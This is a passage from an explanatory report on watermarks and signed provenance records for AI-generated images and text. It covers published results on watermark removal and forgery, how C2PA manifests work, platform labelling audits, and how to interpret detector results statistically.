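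A mark may survive if it affects something that the new model preserves. Cao and colleagues tested four regeneration methods. One of them left Stable Signature with a bit accuracy of 63% and the other marks listed below with at least 95%. The table shows the bit accuracies for the remaining three:

| Watermark | Earlier diffusion method | Newer controlled method | Next-frame method |
|---|---|---|---|
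| Stable Signature | 49% | 47% | 49% |
| VINE | 90% | 71% | 51% |
| Gaussian Shading | 99.7% | 93% | 51% |
| WaveMark | 98% | 79% | 54% |
| SleeperMark | 99% | 88% | 83% |

Stable Signature fell to chance with all three methods, while Gaussian Shading survived two. Gaussian Shading probably did better because it puts its watermark in the starting noise, which influences a picture's layout as well as its fine detail, and these methods are meant to preserve the layout. Stable Signature's image decoder acts only at the end, when it converts the latent to pixels.

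The next-frame method treats the picture as a frame of video and generates the frame that follows. This removes the mark, but the new picture differs substantially from the original. SleeperMark, which a developer trains into the diffusion model, was the only mark in the table to keep much of its message.

Regenerating a picture doesn't always remove its watermark. *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (Goonatilake and Ateniese, 2026) tested two diffusion methods on pictures with a PRC watermark. One removed the watermark from 2 of 186 pictures and the other from 334 of 500. A report that a watermark "survives regeneration" therefore means little unless it specifies the method and how much of the picture changed.

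### Attacks aimed at the detector

An attacker can also calculate small changes that mislead the detector but barely alter how the picture looks. A watermark that survives regeneration can still fail against such attacks. In Cao and colleagues' tests, one of them reduced Gaussian Shading's bit accuracy to 28%. WaveMark's bit accuracy stayed between 84.7% and 98.7% in all five attacks of this type, though its developers chose the tests.

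An accuracy of 28% is itself suspicious, because an unmarked picture should match about half the bits by chance. The attack pushed the picture too far from the mark. Zhu and colleagues found something similar with four starting-noise marks, including Gaussian Shading. After an attack, the AUC fell below 0.1, which means that marked pictures scored lower than unmarked ones more than 90% of the time.

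Their solution is to flag unusually low scores as well as unusually high ones. In the 48-bit example, seven or fewer matches are exactly as improbable as 41 or more, so counting both would double the false-positive rate to about 6 in 10 million. An attacker who knew about the two-sided test could try to stop near 24 matches, so the test works best against attacks that push the count well below that.

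Zhu and colleagues also found that one leaked watermarked picture can be enough to forge the watermark. The detector separated forged pictures from unmarked ones with an AUC of almost 1, as if the forgeries carried the genuine mark. A fixed pattern makes forgery easier because what an attacker learns from one picture applies to all the others. The researchers' own system varies, depending on what the picture shows, where the pattern is placed and at which generation step it is added. A pattern copied from a picture of a dog is therefore likely to be in the wrong place for a picture of a street.

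### Marks in autoregressive image generators

Some image generators, called autoregressive, work more like language models, building a picture from a sequence of visual tokens that each depend on the ones before. Developers can therefore use the green and red lists from text watermarking. To check a picture, the detector has to convert the pixels back into tokens and count the green ones. A small change to the pixels can produce a different token, much as substituting a synonym does in text.

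*On the Robustness of Watermarking for Autoregressive Image Generation* (Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues, 2026) tested three marks of this type, called IndexMark, WMAR and ClusterMark, and also BitMark, which works on a generator that produces individual bits instead of whole tokens. By default, BitMark makes each bit more likely to differ from the one before it. All detection rates below are at a false-positive rate of 1%.

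The three token-based marks were vulnerable to removal. One regeneration method reduced IndexMark's detection rate from 100% to 52%, and another reduced it to 35%. ClusterMark was more resistant to regeneration, but its detection rate fell to 56% after geometric changes such as cropping and rotation. Forgery mostly failed because an attacker has to make a picture convert into a long series of the right tokens, which is difficult without the detector's own conversion network.

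BitMark, by contrast, survived the same regeneration methods but was vulnerable to forgery. Its detector still found the mark in at least 99% of regenerated pictures, probably because the mark influences a very large number of bits. But BitMark uses the same rule for every picture and leaves a faint, regular pattern that others can imitate. One forgery method made the detector accept 72% to 91% of unmarked pictures, depending on how visible the changes were. An attacker who knew the detector's network and the watermark's settings could also reduce detection of marked pictures to zero with almost no visible change.

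A stricter threshold wouldn't fully solve BitMark's forgery problem, because its developers also want to detect weak traces. BitMark passes into models trained on marked pictures, much as a text watermark does in distillation. When 25% of the training pictures were marked, the detector flagged 99% of the new model's output. Developers could use this to keep AI-generated pictures out of future training data. When only 10% were marked, the new model's pictures scored about 3.5 standard deviations above chance. Müller and colleagues conclude that any threshold low enough to catch these would also let forged pictures pass.

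Some people might want that result. A photographer could add BitMark's signal to genuine photos so that companies would filter them out of their training data. Müller and colleagues call this watermark mimicry. It would give the photographer some protection against unwanted use, but anyone else who checked the photos would wrongly conclude that an AI system had made them.

### Traces that removal leaves behind

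Someone who removes a watermark usually wants the picture to pass as ordinary, so Goonatilake and Ateniese asked whether the removal itself can be detected. They collected pictures processed by six removal methods, including an image version of the 2023 attack that changes a watermarked item in many small steps. For each method, they trained a neural network to distinguish the processed pictures from ordinary ones.

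At a target false-positive rate of 1%, each network trained on a single removal method detected at least 99% of the images processed by that method. One network trained on all six methods detected 97.6%. Detection worked even for the method that removed the watermark from only 2 of 186 images, so the networks are detecting traces of the processing rather than the watermark's absence.

They then checked 150 watermarked pictures for each of five methods against three requirements: the watermark had to be gone, the picture had to stay close to the original, and the network had to not detect the trace. Only one of the 750 pictures met all three. One method removed every watermark and kept every picture close to its original, but the network detected the trace in all 150. The next-frame method also removed every watermark, but only six pictures stayed close enough to their originals.

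A network could reach such high rates by learning an irrelevant difference, such as file size, because processed pictures took up more space on average. Goonatilake and Ateniese tested for this by converting everything to an uncompressed format in which all files had the same size. The detection rate for the method they studied most closely didn't change.

Recompression weakens the trace. For the same method, detection fell to 96.6% at JPEG quality 90 and 74.5% at quality 75, again with a false-positive rate of 1%. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it fell from 98.3% to 27.8% at quality 85. This matters for pictures from social media sites, which often compress uploads. Goonatilake and Ateniese suggest training the networks on pictures with the expected amount of compression, but haven't tested whether that would restore detection.

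The networks were also trained on examples of the removal methods they were tested on, so the results don't show that they would catch an unfamiliar one. An attacker can also adjust pictures to evade detection. In one test, such pictures fooled an existing network 99.97% of the time, though a newly trained network could tell them apart perfectly. Goonatilake and Ateniese prove that, under idealised conditions, a removal method could leave no trace. It would have to replace the picture's fine detail with detail that an ordinary picture of the same scene could have had.

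A trace of removal is weaker evidence than a watermark because it doesn't identify the AI system that made the picture. It also doesn't show that the picture ever carried a watermark, since a real photograph put through the same removal program would acquire similar traces. Innocent AI editing could also cause false alarms. When Goonatilake and Ateniese applied light versions of the same kinds of processing, the networks wrongly flagged between 0.4% and 4% of the pictures at a common threshold. The researchers didn't test heavier everyday edits, such as replacing a whole background, which may resemble removal more closely.

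## Attaching signed origin records and combining them with watermarks

Content Credentials are signed metadata that can record which tool made a picture, list later edits and show whether the file has changed since the last signature. They follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include news organisations, camera makers, online platforms and AI companies.

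### How C2PA ties a record to a file

The signed record for one stage of a file's history is called a manifest. Version 2.3 of C2PA's specification describes how a program builds one:

1. The program writes a set of assertions, which are statements about the file. They can cover the tool, the time, the edits and, for a photograph, the camera and location.
2. One assertion contains a hash of the file. The hash skips the part that will hold the manifest, because a manifest can't contain its own hash.
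3. The program lists all the assertions in a claim, along with a hash of each one.
4. It signs the claim with the signer's private key and attaches the signer's certificate, which links the matching public key to a name.
5. It places the manifest inside the file or in an online store. In plain text, it can hide the manifest in characters that don't display.

Steps 2 to 4 form a chain:

h₁ = SHA-256(image), h₂ = SHA-256(assertion containing h₁), signature = Sign(claim containing h₂)

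If someone changes a pixel, the image no longer matches h₁. If they write the new hash into the assertion, the assertion no longer matches h₂. If they update h₂ as well, the signature no longer verifies, and they can't replace it without the signer's private key.

A checker then grades the manifest. A manifest is "well-formed" if it follows the format's rules. It is "valid" if the signature is also genuine, nothing in the manifest has changed and the certificate was in force at the time of signing. It is "trusted" if the checker's trust list also includes the authority that issued the certificate. C2PA maintains an official trust list. As with signed models, a "valid" grade alone is weak evidence of who signed.

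According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, anyone can check the credentials on Claude's files with a free tool, because the check needs no secret key. Only approved organisations can use the company's text watermark detector.

Even a trusted manifest proves only that a known signer made certain statements about this exact file. C2PA separates statements that the signer vouches for from those it collected, such as a caption that a user typed. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) also distinguishes a file's history from whether its content truthfully represents events. For example, a camera can correctly sign a photograph of a staged scene.

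### One image from generation to upload

OpenAI has attached Content Credentials to generated images since 2024. On 19 May 2026 it added Google's SynthID watermark to images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its developer interface. It also opened a public checker that looks for both the credentials and the watermark. In July it extended the watermark and the checker to audio.

Suppose ChatGPT generates a picture of a street, a user crops it, and someone uploads it to a social network. The table shows what the checker should report, based on the rules in OpenAI's *Content provenance*.

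| State of the picture | Content Credentials | SynthID |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded from ChatGPT | Trusted, issued by OpenAI, usually with the model and time | Detected |
| Cropped in an editor that supports C2PA | Trusted, but issued by the editor's maker | Probably detected |
| Cropped in an editor that leaves the old manifest in place | Invalid, because the hash no longer matches | Probably detected |
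| Uploaded to a platform that strips metadata | Not present | Probably detected |

An editor that supports C2PA treats the original picture as an "ingredient". It copies ChatGPT's manifest into the new file and adds its own, which lists the crop and contains a hash of the cropped picture. Only the newest manifest has to match the current pixels. A general C2PA reader can display both stages. OpenAI's checker counts only credentials that OpenAI issued, so if its result is based on the newest manifest, it will return "not detected" for the credentials even though ChatGPT's manifest is still in the file.

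The checker reports a detection whether the manifest is graded "valid" or "trusted", so an assessor should look at the grade as well as the detection result.

A watermark can't provide this kind of history. Each tool could add its own watermark, but Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) warn in the Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication* that repeated watermarking eventually causes detection errors. A watermark is also designed to survive many edits, so it can't show that a file is an exact copy. The hash has the opposite weakness, because resizing a picture breaks the match just as swapping a face does.

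A file's signed history is complete only if every tool used to make or edit it records that step. Young and colleagues point out that someone can copy AI-generated pixels and paste them into a new file, which leaves the AI step out of the new record.

### What platforms keep and display

A platform can discard the credentials, fail to tell viewers about them, or both. The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with credentials to eight large platforms. According to the AI Incident Database, all eight stripped the credentials. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was synthetic, and it put the notice in the video's description.

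Larger audits have counted how often platforms label AI content. In March 2026, Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reported on more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% of them, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Indicator's first audit, in October 2025, found labels on 169 of 516 posts, or 33%. These figures don't show how many platforms kept the credentials in the file, because a platform can read the credentials, add a label and then delete the credentials.

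Much of the variation came from incompatible formats. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC) maintains an older metadata standard without signatures. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* explains that Meta's generator used this older format, which Instagram read but LinkedIn didn't. LinkedIn read C2PA and recognised everything from Google and OpenAI. Pinterest read both formats but couldn't interpret Google's more complex C2PA manifests.

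IPTC recommends that generators write both formats. This would probably lead to more labels, but the unsigned copy would be poor evidence because anyone can edit it. Young and colleagues give the example of an attacker who changes the date on a genuine photograph to pass off an old disaster as a current one.

Generators still marked their images differently in September 2026. In the test files for *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of labelling on four platforms, Meta's image had only the unsigned metadata. Images from OpenAI, Google and the video company Runway had both C2PA metadata and a SynthID watermark. OpenAI's checker recognised only OpenAI's image, while Google's Gemini found SynthID in all three. A SynthID watermark therefore doesn't by itself show that Google's model made an image.

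Users can also remove the credentials before posting. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that deterring this would require checkers to treat missing credentials as suspicious, which is only fair if legitimate content nearly always has them. Young and colleagues worry about how such suspicion would affect people who film human rights abuses on devices without C2PA. A missing record is weak evidence until most genuine photographs carry credentials.

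### Finding the record again

A provider can keep a copy of each manifest and use the watermark as a pointer to it. C2PA calls credentials that can be recovered in this way "durable". The process has four steps:

1. The provider gives the picture a unique number, embeds the number as a watermark and stores the manifest under it.
2. A platform strips the attached manifest.
3. A checker reads the number from the pixels and retrieves the stored manifest.
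4. The checker compares the picture's hash with the one in the manifest.

Reading a pointer is harder than detecting a watermark because every bit of the pointer must be correct. The 48-bit detector in the last section tolerates seven wrong bits, so it identifies about 90% of watermarked pictures when each bit has a 90% chance of surviving. The chance that all 48 bits survive is 0.9⁴⁸, or about 0.6%. The provider therefore has to use some bits for error correction, which leaves fewer for the pointer.

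The stored record also helps expose forgeries. If someone copies the watermark from a picture of a street into a photograph of a politician, the number in the watermark leads to the street picture's manifest. The hash in that manifest won't match the photograph, and a thumbnail there would make the mismatch obvious to a person.

OpenAI's documentation doesn't describe this kind of recovery. OpenAI's checker reports the credentials and the watermark separately, and the watermark result may not include the model or the time. If a platform strips the credentials from the street picture, the checker can still link it to OpenAI, but the user may learn little else.

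Instead of watermarking the pictures it generates, a provider can keep a database of them to search. The simplest version is a log of cryptographic hashes, which finds only exact copies. To find altered copies, the provider can store a "soft" hash of each picture, which stays the same or nearly the same after small changes. Microsoft calls this fingerprinting, though it is unrelated to model fingerprints.

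One simple soft hash shrinks a picture to an 8 by 8 grid and records whether each square is brighter than average, which gives 64 bits. Suppose the database counts two pictures as a match if they differ in at most ten bits. If the bits of unrelated pictures matched as randomly as coin tosses, about one pair in 100 million would match by chance, so a search through a billion stored pictures would return about ten false matches. Real pictures would probably produce more, because many have similar layouts, such as a bright sky above dark ground.

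A soft hash can also miss a small but important edit, such as a changed word on a sign. Young and colleagues therefore recommend that a person review each match. This review raises the cost and requires storing thumbnails as well as hashes. They consider these databases useful for forensic investigators but unsuitable for showing results to the public automatically.

With a database, the provider doesn't have to alter the picture, and nobody can remove an entry by editing their own copy. However, the database contains only what passed through the provider's servers, so a picture made with an open-weight model on someone's own computer has no entry.

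### Which combinations give a trustworthy result

Young and colleagues worked through 60 combinations of results from an attached manifest, a watermark that points to a stored manifest, and a soft-hash database. They assumed that the provider generates and signs the picture on its own secure servers. Only 20 combinations gave high confidence:

- In 16, the attached manifest is valid, its signer is on the trust list and its hash matches the file.
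- In the other four, the attached manifest is missing or doesn't match, but the watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash does.

Of the remaining 40, they rated 28 as low or lowest confidence. In the other 12, a checker could not determine anything about the picture's origin.

The watermark route still requires an exact hash match, so it works only if a platform deletes the manifest and leaves everything the hash covers untouched. A screenshot or recompression changes those bytes, so the result drops to low confidence even if the watermark survives. C2PA also advises signers to include metadata such as camera settings in the hash where possible, so a platform that strips this metadata could break the match without changing any pixels. For most pictures that have passed through social media, the watermark may therefore show where a picture came from but not that it is unaltered.

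Some contradictory results suggest an attack. If the attached manifest doesn't match the file but the watermark leads to one that does, someone has probably replaced the original manifest. If the watermark's manifest is missing from the store but a soft-hash search finds a matching one there, someone may have replaced both the manifest and the watermark. Other results are ambiguous, because a watermark that leads to the wrong record may be a forgery, but a database that failed to respond in time can produce a similar pattern.

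The list omits an important conflict, in which the attached manifest passes every check but the watermark points to a different file's record. An attacker could cause this by taking a screenshot of an AI-generated picture and signing it as a camera photograph with a stolen key. Unless they removed the watermark, it would contradict the signature. Young and colleagues' procedure would miss the conflict because it stops once the attached manifest passes. It is safer to check both marks every time, as OpenAI's checker does.

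The reverse attack makes a real photograph look synthetic. The attacker uses an AI tool to make a trivial change to the photograph, and the tool correctly adds its watermark and manifest. A checker that reads only the watermark may report that the whole photograph is AI-generated. Young and colleagues recommend showing viewers the full manifest, with the edited area marked and a thumbnail of the original, so they can judge how much the edit matters.

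How much a signature can be trusted also depends on the device that produced it. The owner of an ordinary computer controls all its software and may be able to make a program sign false statements. Phones are easier to secure because they can confirm that the signing app is unmodified. Since version 2.3, C2PA's certificates can indicate how secure the signing device is, but verification tools don't yet have a common way to show this to users.

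### What it costs in privacy

A detailed record can expose the person who made the file. A photographer's manifest may contain the time, the location and the camera model, and the certificate may identify the signer. Microsoft has released a prototype that lets people prove a file's authenticity while hiding the signer's identity.

Editors can remove sensitive assertions from an earlier manifest, which C2PA calls redaction. The new claim must record the removal, and editors can't remove the list of edits or the file's hash.

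Stored manifests can undo this protection. Suppose a journalist removes the location from a photograph before publishing it, but an online repository still has the original manifest. Anyone who can read the watermark and search the repository could recover the location. C2PA's *Due Diligence Actions* warns of this risk and recommends that watermark pointers and soft hashes be optional and clearly explained to creators.

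Provider logs can hold even more, including the account and prompt behind a picture. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) proposes that generated images carry information identifying the user, so that investigators could trace harmful posts. The same information could help someone find the author of a lawful but unpopular image. OpenAI tells people not to infer an account or an individual creator from its checker's results.

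Checking a file can also compromise privacy when the user has to upload it. OpenAI's automated checks aren't eligible for its "zero data retention" option, so a newsroom with a confidential source's photograph may prefer to verify the credentials with a C2PA reader that runs offline. Checking for SynthID still requires sending the picture to a company that holds the detector.

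## Interpreting a detection result

A watermark detector checks only whether content carries a watermark used by one provider or, for some images, shared by a few. This is narrower than what a teacher or an editor may want to know, such as whether a student wrote an essay or whether a photograph is genuine.

### What a positive result supports

A positive result means that the provider's system processed at least part of the content, unless the result is a false alarm or the mark was forged. Anthropic says only that Claude "may have" processed marked content, and calls a detected mark "not fully conclusive".

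A detection result doesn't identify who used the system. According to Rijo, OpenAI's text detector reports whether it finds an OpenAI watermark, but not the user, the prompt or the conversation. Watermarked wording in a student's essay could have come from the student's own account, a friend's account, or a web page the student copied.

A positive result also doesn't distinguish writing from editing. If Claude translates a researcher's own paper, the whole translation is marked, but a student who asks Claude for an argument and rewrites it in their own words may produce text with no mark. Brian Earp and three colleagues make a similar point about academic publishing. *Watermarks are not the solution* (Earp, 2026) summarises their point, which is that even perfect detection might reveal little about how much a person contributed intellectually.

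The score also doesn't show what share of a text came from AI. Suppose a 400-token essay has 240 green tokens, where chance would give 200. A model could have written the whole essay with a moderate watermark that makes 60% of its tokens green. It could also have written half the essay with a stronger watermark that makes 70% green, giving 140 green tokens in its half and 100 in the human half. The z-score is 4 in both cases. The AI share is easier to estimate for video and audio, because Google's public detector shows which segments carry the mark.

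Finally, a watermark does not indicate whether content is true, since models and people can both write accurate or false weather reports. Someone may also have changed the content after the system marked it.

### Why a negative result doesn't show human authorship

The simplest explanation for a negative result is often that the text came from a different company's model, or from an open-weight model run without a watermark. Even if the text came from a model made by the detector's company, it may not have been marked. OpenAI's watermark is on by default only for eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the European Union, and business customers who build on its models have to switch it on. OpenAI's detector would therefore normally find no watermark in an essay that ChatGPT wrote for a student in Canada. Anthropic marks text worldwide, but some older Claude models may not do so reliably if a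 developer changes settings such as the temperature. Detectors can also miss short or edited passages, as the textGrain results showed.

Suppose an assessor has 1,000 essays, 500 written by people and 500 by AI systems. Only 200 of the AI essays carry the watermark that the detector looks for. With a detection rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector flags 160 of the watermarked essays, about three of the other AI essays and about five of the human ones. AI systems wrote 337 of the remaining 832 essays, so a negative result lowers the probability of AI authorship only from 50% to about 41%.

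*Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire* (Ziv, 2026) warns that these tools may give people false confidence in content marked as genuine. One example would be treating a negative result as proof of human authorship.

### How the base rate changes a positive result

The probability that a flagged text is unmarked depends on the base rate, which is the share of marked texts among all texts checked, as well as on the false-positive rate. Many people confuse this probability with the false-positive rate.

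The table shows how a detector with an 80% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate would classify 1,000 texts. OpenAI reported roughly these rates for 200-token psychology passages.

| Marked texts among the 1,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 5 | 99% |
| 100 | 80 | 9 | 90% |
| 10 | 8 | 10 | 45% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 10 | 7% |

The same detector is right nine times out of ten in one group and wrong more often than right in another. The general rule is

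odds after a positive = odds before × (detection rate / false-positive rate)

Here the ratio is 80. If 10 texts in 1,000 are marked, the odds before the test are 10 to 990. Multiplying by 80 gives odds of 800 to 990, or about a 45% chance that a flagged text is marked.

Editing marked texts causes misses and also makes positive results less reliable. If writers had changed enough words in the 100 marked texts to lower the detection rate to 17%, the detector would give 17 correct alarms and nine false ones, so only 65% of its alarms would be correct.

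A stricter threshold makes positives more reliable but misses more marked texts. If the scores of marked and unmarked texts follow bell curves of equal width, cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% lowers the detection rate from 80% to about 53%. With 10 marked texts among 1,000, the detector would find about five of them and raise about one false alarm, so about 84% of its alarms would be correct.

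The assessor can learn more from the score itself than from a yes or no. Under the same assumption, a text with a z-score of z is

e^(μz − μ²/2)

times as likely to occur among marked texts as among unmarked ones, where μ is the average score of marked texts. For this detector μ is about 3.17. A text that only just reaches the threshold of 2.33 is about 10 times as likely to occur among marked texts, and a text that scores 4 is about 2,100 times as likely. If 10 texts in 1,000 are marked, the probability that the text carries the mark is about 10% in the first case and 96% in the second. A tool that reports both texts as "watermark detected" hides this difference.

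### Running several detectors

An assessor who doesn't know which AI system a writer might have used may run every available detector. Each one adds a chance of a false alarm. With five detectors at 1% each, and unrelated keys, the probability that at least one flags an unmarked text is

1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9%

If 10 of the 1,000 texts carry one provider's mark, the five detectors would together produce about eight correct alarms and 49 false ones, so only about 14% of the flagged texts would be marked. To keep the overall false-positive rate at 1%, each detector would need a rate of about 0.2%. The same problem arises if someone checks several drafts or excerpts of one essay and reports only a positive result.

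### Forged watermarks

An attacker might forge a company's watermark to blame the company for a defamatory article, or to make a rival's honest work look machine-written.

In *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark* (2024), Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev of ETH Zurich tested how easily an attacker could forge the watermark without the key. They sent 30,000 queries to a small model that used SynthID-Text, and a program learned from the responses which words the watermark favours. Another model then used this information to write new texts. A forgery counted as successful if GPT-4 rated the text as high quality and the detector accepted it at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

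Forgeries succeeded more than 80% of the time against older schemes with green and red lists. A longer window reduced the success rate to 15%, SynthID-Text's tournament to 9%, and skipping repeated windows to 4%. When the attackers tripled the number of queries, the rate rose to 15%. However, with enough text, a separate test could usually distinguish the forgeries from genuine SynthID-Text output.

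Even with a 4% success rate, an attacker who makes 25 independent attempts has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. But an attacker without access to the detector can't tell which attempt worked, which is one argument for keeping detectors private.

The longer window made SynthID-Text's watermark easier to remove by paraphrasing. An ordinary paraphrasing program removed it from more than 90% of texts of about 1,000 tokens, but removed the older watermarks much less often.

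Cryptographers have tried to rule out forgery altogether. Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026), in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, start from digital signatures, which normally fail if a single character changes. They construct a "robust" signature that still verifies if the text is close to one that the model produced, and prove two guarantees:

- **Unforgeability:** an attacker can't produce a text that the detector accepts unless it is close to something the model really wrote.
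- **Recoverability:** whenever the detector finds the watermark, it also identifies the original text.

Unforgeability still allows small malicious edits, such as one changed word in a model's medical advice. With recoverability, the detector can produce the original text, which shows the change.

The scheme measures closeness by Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two texts differ, so it tolerates substitutions but not insertions or deletions. Replacing "grey" with "overcast" in "The weather today was cold and grey" changes one position. Inserting "very" before "cold" shifts every later word, so the last three of the original seven positions no longer match. Ordinary editing constantly inserts and deletes words, which causes such shifts. As with any digital signature, the guarantee also requires the provider to keep its signing key secret.

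### Watermarks as court evidence

Judges in US federal courts use the Daubert standard, named after a 1993 Supreme Court case, to decide whether to admit scientific evidence. They consider whether a method is testable, has been reviewed by experts, has a known error rate, has standards governing its use and is generally accepted by specialists. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (Tamim and Khan, July 2026) applied these criteria to three text watermarks: the green and red lists of Kirchenbauer and colleagues, a variant called Unigram that uses the same green list throughout, and an open-source version of SynthID-Text.

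For each watermark, the researchers generated two texts from each of 15 prompts. A small model then paraphrased every text 15 times, and they kept the 846 paraphrases that preserved the meaning and changed enough of the wording.

| | Green and red lists | Unigram | SynthID-Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked texts detected before paraphrasing | 9 of 30 | 5 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Paraphrases kept | 304 | 306 | 236 |
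| Paraphrases of detected texts that lost the mark | 100 of 100 | 41 of 41 | 58 of 59 |
| Paraphrased human texts wrongly flagged | 0 of 237 | 0 of 237 | 10 of 184 |
| Forensic score out of 60 | 37 | 40 | 35 |

Tamim and Khan conclude that all three watermarks are testable and peer-reviewed but lack a stable error rate and governing standards. They rate general acceptance as partial because researchers accept the methods but forensic practitioners don't yet use them.

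The forensic score is their own invention. It awards up to five points on each of 12 criteria, such as robustness, documentation and repeatability. A method with at least 40 points counts as "conditionally" ready for court if it also passes three mandatory checks:

- Its error rates are documented, and others can calculate them independently.
- Paraphrasing raises the detection score less than 20% of the time.
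- Repeated tests give the same results.

Unigram reached exactly 40 points and passed all three checks, although it failed to detect 25 of the 30 texts it had marked. Tamim and Khan present this as evidence that a points system can hide the fact that a method is useless.

The experiment's design made some of these failures likely. The texts were only 50 tokens long, and the threshold for the two green-list methods was 4.0 standard deviations. If half the vocabulary is green, a 50-token text needs 40 green tokens (80%) to reach that threshold, while a 400-token text needs only 60%. The SynthID-Text detector used a fixed cut-off near the average score of unmarked text, instead of one set to achieve a chosen false-positive rate. Its 5.4% false-positive rate is therefore weak evidence of how a properly calibrated detector would perform.

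The study included 846 paraphrases, but the finding that paraphrasing removes the mark almost every time comes from only 200 paraphrases of 20 detected texts. Tamim and Khan also used small models, one type of attack and one random seed, and they didn't test Google's production system.

Paraphrasing a text after it has been tested doesn't make a positive result on the original any less reliable. A defence lawyer who paraphrased the prosecution's text in court and showed that the watermark had disappeared would therefore have a weak defence. The accused would have a stronger one if the detector often flagged similar texts that had no watermark. The green-list methods made no such errors in 237 attempts each, which is still consistent with a false-positive rate of up to 1.6%.

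Tamim and Khan cite a larger evaluation that better supports the concern about unstable error rates. In it, the same green-list watermark, under the same attack, had a detection rate of 86% on one model and 33% on another. An expert witness would therefore need figures for the model, detector setting and kind of text in dispute.

### Who can use each detector

By late 2026, anyone could check images, video and audio for several companies' watermarks, but text detectors were still restricted.

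| Detector | Content | Whose marks it finds | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's SynthID Detector | Images, video, audio | Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, with Apple to follow | Anyone with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account |
| OpenAI's verification page | Images, audio | OpenAI | Anyone |
| OpenAI's text detector | Text | OpenAI | Researchers and expert organisations that OpenAI approves case by case |
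| Anthropic's text detector | Text | Anthropic | Eligible organisations, such as regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, researchers and schools, and some businesses checking their own Claude output |

Google opened its detector to the public in early October, after more than a year of limited testing. *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) presents it as a way to identify content from Google and its partners. *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) criticises it for requiring an account from one of the three companies.

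*Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the detector's site limits daily use and bans automated bulk checking. Google warns users that a negative result doesn't entirely rule out AI, that the detector can in very rare cases flag unmarked content, and that they should look for other evidence before deciding.

Google hasn't published the site's error rates. Google's tests of a related version of SynthID used a false-positive rate of 0.1%. People make about a million SynthID checks a day across Google's products. If the public tools had the same rate and most of the files were unmarked, they would produce nearly 1,000 false alarms a day.

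OpenAI gives "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives" as its reason for keeping the text detector off the public web. This is a reasonable worry, because many people would use a public tool to check texts they have little reason to suspect, and the fewer of those texts are watermarked, the larger the share of positive results that are false. But restricted access also puts anyone facing an accusation at a disadvantage. A university may be able to use Anthropic's detector, while the student it accuses can't repeat the test or try it on their earlier essays.

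### Whether text detection could be public

Researchers usually also argue for secrecy on the grounds that attackers could use a public detector to guide their edits. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026), from Meta and the University of Maryland, measured how much this would help attackers. The study used 1,000 watermarked answers averaging 360 tokens for the removal tests and 1,000 human-written answers for the forgery tests, with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against a watermark equivalent to TextSeal when the public detector used both of its keys.

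| What the attacker sees | Removal by rephrasing | Removal by editing 10% of the text | Forgery by rephrasing | Forgery by editing 10% of the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82% | 7% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| A yes or no | 93% | 8% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| The score of every token | 99.5% | 98% | 6% | 48% |

Keeping a detector private provides little protection against watermark removal, since rephrasing removes the watermark 82% of the time without access to the detector. A yes-or-no answer mainly helps an attacker know when to stop editing. Publishing every token's score is far more dangerous because it makes forgery practical. Publishing only an overall p-value, the probability that unmarked text would score at least as high, is almost as risky because an attacker can change one word, see how the p-value changes and work out that word's score.

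This conflicts with what assessors need, because the exact score makes a positive result much easier to interpret. A provider could give the public a yes or no and give scores only to approved organisations.

Milis and colleagues propose a further safeguard that relies on TextSeal's two keys. The provider publishes a detector for only one of them, and its private detector works in two stages:

1. It combines the scores from both keys and decides whether the text carries the watermark.
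2. It subtracts the private key's score from the public key's score. In an honest text the two should be about equal. A forger who can see only the public score will usually raise that one much more.

Unmarked 300-token text scores 300 on average with either the public or the private key. Suppose a genuine watermarked text of that length scores 360 with the public key and 352 with the private one. The difference of 8 is well within chance variation, which has a standard deviation of about 24. A forger might raise the public score to 450 and leave the private score at 300. The combined score would still pass as watermarked, but the difference of 150 is about six standard deviations from zero.

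To calculate the exact probability, the detector takes the difference between the two scores at each token and randomly flips the signs of these differences many times. If the resulting totals are rarely as large as the observed total, someone has probably tampered with the text.

An attacker can partly avoid this test by stopping before the gap becomes too wide. When the attacker could see every token's public score, the best forgery of this kind passed the public detector 99.9% of the time and both private stages 45% of the time. With the same access, careful rephrasing removed the watermark from 99% of texts, compared with 81% without any detector. When the detector gave only a yes or no, removal succeeded about as often as without a detector.

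These results make a good case for a public yes-or-no text detector that limits the number of checks. They come from Meta's tests on its own watermark and small open-weight models, so other providers would need to repeat the tests. A detector with only half the signal would also miss more short texts. The proposal addresses attackers, whereas OpenAI's stated worry is honest users who get a wrong answer.

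A different approach gives each examiner their own key. In *Do Androids Dream of a Dead Internet*, Brimhall, Eldridge and colleagues (2026) describe how someone could use this to check whether they are chatting with a bot. The examiner hides a short cryptographic message in an ordinary-looking question. If the question reaches a participating provider's model, the provider calculates a key from the message and its own secret number. The examiner can calculate the same key independently. The model marks its reply with that key, and the examiner checks for the mark. This works only when the examiner can write part of the prompt, so it can't help a teacher check a finished essay.

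### Wording a result

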